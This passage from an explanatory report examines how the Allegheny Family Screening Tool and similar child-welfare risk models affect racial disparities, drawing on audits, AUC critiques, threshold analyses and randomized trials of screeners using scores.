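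Scores from the tool's first months of use fit this pattern. The county reported that 47% of Black children and 39% of white children received scores from 15 to 20 through the end of 2017. Those six bands held 30% of the reference sample. Scores from 1 to 9 held 45% of the sample, but 10% of Black children and 18% of white children received them. Household size may not explain all of this shift. Version 1 also used the higher of two models' scores for each child, and families may have changed since the sample was collected.

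Some of the extra flags are justified, because a household with five children is more likely than a smaller one to include a child who needs help. But a large household can also reach the threshold simply because the model made five estimates and one of them happened to be too high.

### What grouping does to the racial gap

The ACLU compared several ways of showing the scores, using the county's referrals from 2010 to 2014. When each child kept an individual score, the shares of Black and other families at each score were similar, except at 1 and 20. When the ACLU gave each household the highest score of any child in it, scores rose for everyone, but more for Black households, and the gap was especially wide at 20. Under the protocol rules, 33% of Black households would have been classified as high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

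The county's own figures for Version 1 imply nearly the same gap. The mandatory group contained 24% of referrals. Black families made up 51% of that group and 37% of all referrals, so the tool would have flagged about 33% of referrals for Black families and 19% of the rest.

The gap grows with the number of people listed on the referral, reaching the 17.4 points mentioned earlier for referrals that list five or more. The auditors also found that Black households had higher scores on average than other households with the same number of children, so referral size alone does not explain the gap.

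The distribution of high scores among families may also matter. Suppose that two groups each have 100 families with three children, and that 45 of the 300 children in each group score 18 or more, so the groups look identical in a table of individual scores. If those 45 children come from 15 families in one group and 45 families in the other, the county flags 15% of families in the first group and 45% in the second.

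Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who carried out the audit, say in a summary for general readers that they modeled what the scores would have been rather than counting the families the county actually flagged. The gap also doesn't measure error, since removals may have been more common among Black households. But the comparison does show that the choice of display has a large effect on the gap, even with the same model and children. The county could have run this comparison before the launch.

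### Testing children, deciding about households

Most published tests of the AFST check whether a child with a high score was later removed, which can make the tool look more accurate than it is in use. Suppose a model gives a score of 18 or more to 50% of children who are later removed and 10% of children who are not. Judged child by child, it separates the two groups well. But if the children's scores are independent, a household with five children who all stay at home has a 41% chance of a flag, not much lower than the 50% chance for a household whose only child is later removed.

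The ACLU tested six combinations of scores and outcomes. One compared each household's highest score with whether the agency removed any child from that household. The tool often looked best when the ACLU measured it as the county had, with individual scores and outcomes. Some of the household measures gave a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and wider racial gaps.

The criticism applies to only some of what the county published. In its report on Version 2, the county measured the High-Risk Protocol by referral, counting how many flagged referrals led to the removal of at least one child. But the report's comparisons by race, including the separate AUCs for Black children and others, are of individual children.

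An AUC for Black children also compares removed Black children only with Black children who stayed at home, whereas a screener uses the same scale for everyone. The auditors therefore also used the cross-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a child from one group who had the outcome above a child from another group who did not.

In the opening section's example of a calibrated model, the agency removed 25% of children in group A but 13% in group B.

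| Removed child from | Child not removed from | Chance that the removed child ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 0.70 |
| Group B | Group B | 0.62 |
| Group A | Group B | 0.87 |
| Group B | Group A | 0.45 |

The ordinary AUCs in the first two rows are fairly close. The AUC in the last row is worse than chance, which means the model usually scores a child from group A who stayed at home as high as, or higher than, a child from group B whom the agency removed. An agency that relied on these scores would investigate many harmless families in group A while overlooking children in group B.

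The ACLU found that cross-AUC was significantly worse for Black people than for others under all six measures. This is a concern for Black families whose children are safe, but it doesn't prove that the model misestimates Black children's chance of removal. The model in the table, for example, is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet its cross-AUCs differ because removal is more common in group A. The auditors say they don't intend these measures to settle whether the tool is fair.

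*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a broader critique co-written by two of the auditors, concludes that common ways of validating models with AUC are not robust and are often invalid. For a tool like the AFST, the most useful supplement to AUC would be a table showing, by race and number of children, the share of households the rule flags and the share of those flags followed by a removal.

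### Where to put the threshold

Any threshold reflects a judgment about which cases matter most and how many the agency can handle. For Version 1, the county chose the threshold to include as many children as possible who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. The mandatory group included 49% of the 123 such cases in the data, about twice the share expected from flagging 24% of referrals at random. Many of those incidents had happened before the referral or at the same time, so the 49% shows that the model flags such families, but not that investigations would have prevented the deaths or near-deaths.

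Other programs, such as New York City's reviews of open investigations, can take only a limited number of families, so capacity sets the threshold. A budget cut raises that threshold, which can widen the relative gap between groups even if the model doesn't change.

In an invented county, groups A and B each have 1,000 families, and the agency offers help to the highest scores first.

| Score | Families in group A | Families in group B |
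|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 18 or 19 | 120 | 80 |
| 17 or less | 800 | 900 |

With 300 places, the agency helps 20% of group A and 10% of group B, a ratio of 2. With 100 places, it helps 8% and 2%, so the ratio rises to 4 while the absolute gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. The cut in places reduces a group B family's chance of getting help by four-fifths, but an official who looks at the absolute gap will think it made the program more equal.

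*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyzes this effect with data on homeless shelters in a large North American city. If the city ranked families above single adults and had housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get a place. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees would be 26% more likely to be housed, because more of them are in families. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults would cut that figure to 13%. The ratio between the two groups' chances would then stay roughly constant as the budget shrank, since families and single adults would keep their shares of the places.

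### Does a more accurate model widen the gap?

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, add that accuracy and scarcity reinforce each other. In their model, risk follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, but the average in group A is higher by Δ standard deviations. The score has a correlation of ρ with the true risk within each group, and the agency selects everyone who scores above a threshold t. When t is high, the ratio of the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to

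e^(t·ρ·Δ)

Because the three quantities multiply, a small gap between the groups matters little when the agency can serve nearly everyone but a lot when it can serve only a few. With Δ at 0.5, as in the team's simulation, an agency that selects 5% of people using a perfectly accurate score picks 7.4% of group A and 2.6% of group B, a ratio of about 2.9. If ρ is 0.5 and the other assumptions stay the same, it picks about 6.3% and 3.7%, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio falls because random errors in the score lead the agency to select some people in group B whom it would pass over with a perfect ranking.

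The team tested this on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency. A family's risk score was the share of its case notes in which the language model from the earlier Canadian study found no progress toward the family's goals. The average score was 0.443 for families served by the agency's Inner Toronto teams and 0.385 for those served by its Outer Toronto teams.

| Share of families selected | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Gap in points | Ratio |
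|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 3.1 | 1.03 |
| 55% | 60.6% | 52.4% | 8.2 | 1.16 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 11.1 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 5.9 | 2.84 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the last row is based on very few families. Selecting 5% means choosing about 29 families, about 16 from Inner Toronto and 13 from Outer Toronto. If four of the 16 had been from Outer Toronto instead, the ratio would have been about 1.6.

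The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. Moon and colleagues added random noise to the existing scores rather than comparing a better model with a worse one. They found that the two areas' chances of selection moved closer together, as they would for any ranking, accurate or not. The theory also assumes that the groups really differ in whatever the agency wants to measure. If children in both groups are equally safe and the model scores one group too high because of biased records, a more accurate model would narrow the gap.

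Even where the difference in risk is real, noise is a poor way to make selection more equal, because it takes places from families in greater need. Whether a high ratio harms a group also depends on what selection leads to. It harms group B if selected families get a housing voucher, but group A if they get an unwanted investigation.

Moon and colleagues suggest giving equal priority to everyone above a certain score and drawing lots among them. In the invented county, a lottery for 100 places among the 300 families with scores of 18 or more would help 6.7% of group A and 3.3% of group B, which brings the ratio back to 2. But about 67 of the 100 families with a score of 20 would miss out. That may be acceptable for a voluntary program if the model can't reliably distinguish an 18 from a 20. A lottery would also let the county measure whether the help works, by comparing winners with losers.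 A lottery would be much harder to defend for deciding which reports of danger to investigate.

The AFST already treats scores of 18, 19 and 20 alike, and the county investigates more than 40% of the referrals it has discretion over, so scarcity is far less extreme than in the Toronto example. The risk would grow if a staff shortage led the county to reserve the High-Risk Protocol for scores of 20, where the ACLU found the widest racial gap. Moon and colleagues recommend that agencies report the ratio between groups at several levels of capacity. Allegheny could do this from its existing scores before changing the threshold.

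## How biased scores affect decisions about families

Even above the AFST's high-risk threshold, a person makes the final decision to investigate. Bias in a score can therefore affect a family only by changing what a screener, supervisor or caseworker does. To detect such changes, researchers can compare the decisions the agency would have made by following the score automatically, the decisions workers made without a score, and the decisions they made with one. Studies that compare different pairs of these can seem to contradict each other even when all of them are correct.

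Suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals about each of two groups, A and B, and 400 of group A's referrals and 200 of group B's have high scores. Before screeners can see the scores, they investigate 70% of group A's high-scoring referrals and 40% of its others. For group B, they investigate 50% of high-scoring referrals and 35% of the others. Once they can see the scores, they investigate 75% of high-scoring referrals and 35% of the others in both groups.

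| Who decides | Investigated, group A | Investigated, group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Screeners with the score | 51% | 43% | 8 |
| The score alone (all high scores, no others) | 40% | 20% | 20 |

Researchers could describe this result as the tool narrowing the screeners' gap from 14 points to 8, or as screeners narrowing the tool's gap from 20 points to 8. In this example, screeners treated referrals with the same score differently depending on the group until they could see the scores. The remaining 8-point gap comes entirely from group A's larger number of high scores. If biased records inflated those scores, the bias has affected the decisions, though less than if the agency had followed the scores automatically.

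### Screeners compared with the score alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions Allegheny County's staff made with the AFST to those the tool would have produced alone, using referrals from August 2016 to July 2018, when Version 1 was in use. If the county had followed the score strictly, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

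The team also watched screeners at work and interviewed them. Screeners considered everything they knew about a referral, most of which the model did not have, and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The AFST was better than the staff at predicting re-referral and removal, the outcomes its developers trained it on, but screeners were not trying to predict those outcomes. Many separate disagreements with the score together produced the narrower gap.

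The county has never let the tool decide alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison "purely theoretical". It is still useful because some critics fear that a county short of money will one day automate these decisions, and the high-risk default is already a step toward automation. Of the children in referrals that screeners had discretion over between August 2016 and May 2018, 29.3% had a removal score high enough for a "mandatory" investigation.

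The 9-point gap does not measure what screeners would have done without the tool, because they had seen the score. Cheng and colleagues also found a somewhat wider racial gap in the county's decisions from before the launch. In their data, staff using the tool had a narrower gap than either staff alone or the tool alone, as in the invented example.

Human review can also widen racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations for certain kinds of defendants. The resulting racial gap was wider than the recommendations alone would have produced and wider than it had been before the judges used the algorithm.

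### Before and after the AFST

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the AFST changed the racial gap in the county's own decisions. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published their study in July 2026. It covers 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, and counts a referral as Black if at least one child on it is Black. The core of the analysis is a regression:

investigated = β₀·Black + β₁·After + β₂·(Black × After) + controls + error

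"Black" and "After" are each 1 or 0, and "After" is 1 for referrals made after the county launched the tool. β₀ is the racial gap before the launch, and β₂ is the change in that gap. The controls include the type of allegation, the type of caller, and the number and ages of the children. β₂ measures the tool's effect only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool.

For removals, the researchers could relax this assumption by using CPS referrals, which the AFST does not cover, as a comparison group. Between 2015 and 2019, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.8 points among GPS referrals and by 0.1 points among CPS referrals. They use the difference, 1.7 points, as their estimate of the tool's effect.

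| Racial gap | Before the AFST | Reduction | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in, unadjusted | 10.9 points | 3.3 points | 31% |
| Screening in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points | 48% |
| Screening in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points | 65% |
| Removal within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | 48% |

These figures replace larger ones from a 2023 draft, and the larger figures still circulate. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives reductions of 83% in the screening gap for the highest-risk referrals and 73% in the removal gap. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) write in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that the draft also found that the tool narrowed the gap in case openings. The main text of the published article gives no estimate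 for case openings.

The screening result is fairly solid. It held when the researchers dropped children with a referral in the previous 12 months, and when they dropped referrals made by the agency's own staff. They found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch. Among the 29 screeners with at least 20 referrals in each period, racial gaps also varied less from one screener to another after the launch. However, the overall gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then rose part of the way back. The reduction lasted only among high-scoring referrals.

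The removal result is weaker because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no effect. The estimated effect is also large compared with the change in screening. About 9% of screened-in GPS referrals led to a removal within three months, so closing 3.3 points of the screening gap would normally close about 0.3 points of the removal gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the larger effect to a change in which children the county investigated, with more high-risk white children among them. That is possible, but this change would have to account for most of the estimated effect.

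The two authors who built the AFST, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data analytics company. Their involvement is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis, and researchers can apply to the county for the data.

An earlier evaluation, which the county commissioned from outside researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, was less favorable. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in screening but may have widened the gap in accuracy. The evaluation covered only 17 months of the tool's use and had limited power to detect effects.

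Rittenhouse and colleagues assessed accuracy by counting two kinds of apparent mistake. One was closing a referral when a child on it went into foster care within six months. The other was investigating a family when no child was removed in that time or the investigator substantiated no allegations. The table gives each as a share of GPS referrals.

| Apparent mistake | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
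|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a removal followed | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no removal followed | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Results improved in all six comparisons. Unnecessary investigations, defined the same way, became more common among CPS referrals, so a general trend in removals or substantiation is unlikely to explain the improvement. But among high-scoring GPS referrals, investigations without a removal increased because the default sent more of these families to an investigator.

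### A randomized trial in Colorado

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else changed when the tool was introduced. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided this problem in *Better Together?* with a randomized trial, which ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The February 2026 version of their paper covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

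In this county, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned each household to have a score or not, and households stayed in the same group if they were reported again. For households with a score, the team could see each child's score from 1 to 20, with the highest one most prominent. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, from less than 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. The model used past records but no information from the current allegation. Workers did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases.

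The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after the referral. Children without a score averaged 0.17 later admissions for injuries, and those with a score averaged about 0.13, a reduction of 21%. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit, including visits linked to drugs and to deliberate injury, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children with a score, which is just significant at the 5% level. The two groups went to hospital about equally often overall, so the tool had not simply made parents more reluctant to seek care.

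The evidence on disparities is less certain. Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. With it, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error.

Among children in the trial with below-median scores, workers without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Workers with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Referrals averaged more than two children each, so those 23 could come from about ten families. The result is encouraging for a county concerned about investigating safe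 Black families, but the 60-point figure is based on too few families to apply elsewhere.

Workers with the tool investigated families at almost the same rate at every score, and so did workers without it. Grimon and Mills give several reasons. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. It also rules out investigating a family with a long history if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

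Yet the teams with scores seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate. Among the children they did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower than among those the other teams did not investigate. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children referred by teams with scores, compared with 6% for the other teams. Teams with scores also mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and used more words that separated new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on the current allegation. The notes are consistent with this explanation, but the trial cannot prove it, and a simple reminder to consider the family's history might have worked as well.

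If the explanation is right, bias in the ranking had little direct influence on which families the county investigated, but it would have had much more if the scores alone had decided. Grimon and Mills calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income would all have been wider than when workers used the tool. Hispanic and low-income children would also have faced more investigations than when workers decided without it. As in Allegheny County, workers with the tool came closest to equal investigation rates.

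### When workers disregard a score

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues used a technical fault that had produced some wrong scores to test whether Allegheny County's screeners followed the AFST blindly. Screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool's launch, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the fault affected a small fraction of referrals and that the wrong scores were generally close to the right ones, so the test involved few large errors.

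Screeners may find bias harder to notice than a technical fault. A score lowered by a fault will look odd next to a file with five earlier referrals. But if neighbors reported a safe family five times, the high score matches the long file, and the screener has no obvious reason to doubt either. The results from the fault are therefore good evidence that screeners catch some technical errors, but not that they correct for over-reporting.

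In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed what workers said in 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 referrals, for an average of 12 minutes each. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see scores.

Workers readily accepted a score that matched the decision they had already reached. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one worker said. Workers found scores in the middle of the range useless, because the team had to say yes or no. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually dismissed it, saying that the tool gave too much weight to old history or to factors such as a parent's drinking, or that it did not take the current allegation into account. One team closed a referral with a score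 of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns.

A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse that it had been about to close. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to pass new concerns about sexual abuse to colleagues who already had an open referral on the child. Both changes brought the family more scrutiny. If this pattern is general, scores that are too high change more decisions than scores that are too low, and a group with inflated scores will face more investigations while other groups face as many as before.

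Two cases are too few to establish that pattern, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their sample was too small to rule one out. Within their margin of error, ten extra points on the score could have cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raised them by about 80%.

A much larger study suggests the opposite. Haim and Vaithianathan used about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. With the scores, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of the remaining families to a less intrusive track. The scores did not affect how teams handled higher-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time. Workers may respond to low scores in one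 county and high scores in another, so it is risky to predict the effect of a biased model from its scores.

Whether a family is investigated can also depend on who handles the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than newer ones to screen in a referral, even when the score and other features of the case were the same. Experience may help senior workers notice danger, or it may make them more cautious about closing a case. Either way, two families with identical scores can face different chances of an investigation, and an agency that checks only its model for bias would miss this difference.

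### Rules that give a score more force

A score has more influence when the agency ties a default action to it. In Allegheny County, the gap narrowed mostly at scores of 18 to 20, where the High-Risk Protocol makes an investigation the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that tools without such a default may have different effects. The Colorado trial supports this, since workers there could ignore the score and their investigation rates did not follow it.

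The default leaves screeners less room to treat families with the same score differently, which is probably why the gap narrowed. But it also leaves them less room to correct a wrong score. If high scores overstate the danger to Black children, that error is more likely to affect screeners' decisions under the default than when they see only a score.

Scores can also affect decisions after the hotline. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors use scores to decide which cases need closer attention. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and later referrals fell. Lower-risk cases changed little. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

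The Northampton results are the clearest evidence that a score can change who goes into foster care. A biased AFST score can lead to a removal only after an investigation by staff who never see the score, but Northampton has no such safeguard. The fall in later referrals may mean that children were safer, or only that more of them were away from home.

Eiermann (2024) studied tools that agencies use during investigations in 121 counties across eight states. After a county adopted one, confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1%. The decrease occurred mainly among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children, with no significant change among white children. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such tools generally expose minority families to harsher treatment. But fewer confirmations could mean fewer false findings or more missed maltreatment,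 and we cannot tell which from this study.

### Fewer investigations of one group or more of another

An agency can narrow a racial gap by investigating fewer Black families, more white families, or both. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, objected that Allegheny County was claiming success for "ensnaring more white children in the system" (NCCPR, 2019). The group argued that the aim should be to draw in fewer children of color.

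The unadjusted figures in Rittenhouse and colleagues' study do not fit that description well. They imply that the share of referrals the county screened in fell by about 4 percentage points for Black children and by less than 1 point for white children. Between 2015 and 2019, the share leading to removal within three months fell by about 1.4 points for Black children and rose by about 0.5 points for white children. These figures also reflect everything else that changed in the county over those years, so only the difference between the groups is evidence of the tool's effect. NCCPR's objection fits high-scoring referrals better, since the county investigated more of them after the launch and the extra investigations seem to have disproportionately involved white families.

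Those extra investigations could help or harm families. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the threshold for a default investigation with children just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the default. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and received more preventive health care, and these effects were similar for children of different races. The parents of children just above the threshold were also more likely to go to jail.

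For children near the threshold, investigating more white families may therefore be an improvement, and investigating fewer Black families may leave some children less safe. Parents can still reasonably count the jailing and the intrusion as harms. The result is also limited evidence about families with low scores, for whom an investigation may be just as intrusive but prevent less danger. A county could therefore defend investigating fewer low-scoring families and more high-scoring ones, but it would have to decide how much intrusion is justified to prevent an injury.

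### Judging decisions by biased outcomes

Allegheny's apparent improvement in accuracy is measured by later removals, so it has the same weakness as the outcome label. After the launch, 2.7% of referrals about Black children were closed but followed by a removal within six months, compared with 1.2% of referrals about white children. Taken at face value, these figures mean that screeners missed serious danger more than twice as often when the children were Black, which would be an argument for investigating more Black families.

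But the comparison assumes that the agency removes children in equal danger at equal rates. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that Black children were removed at a 55% higher rate than white children in equal danger. If the same were true of the referrals Allegheny closed, an equal rate of missed danger would appear as removal rates of 1.2% for white children and about 1.8% for Black children. That would explain some of the gap in the comparison but not all of it.

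Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that removals can be wrong or biased, but argue that the AFST probably did not change how often this happens. If they are right, the improvement over time is informative even though the difference between the groups is not. Their argument is plausible because investigators do not see the score. However, a tool trained to predict removal will tend to do well on a test that uses removal to define a mistake.

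The researchers also estimated the screening gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, and found that it fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. Here too, they used foster care placement to measure maltreatment. They report similar results with later investigations instead, but investigations, like placements, are the agency's own decisions.

Judging decisions by hospital records instead of agency records can change the conclusion. In the Colorado trial, injury admissions fell by 21%, while new referrals fell by a statistically insignificant 5%. A researcher who had only the agency's records might have concluded that the tool did not help children.

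That trial had too few Black children to show whether they benefited as much as others. In Allegheny County, about half of GPS referrals involve a Black child, and researchers have already linked AFST scores to hospital visits. They could compare injuries before and after the tool's launch for Black and white children separately, and within each group, for referrals the county closed and those it investigated. Some families go to a hospital more readily than others, but that would distort the change over time only if their habits also changed.
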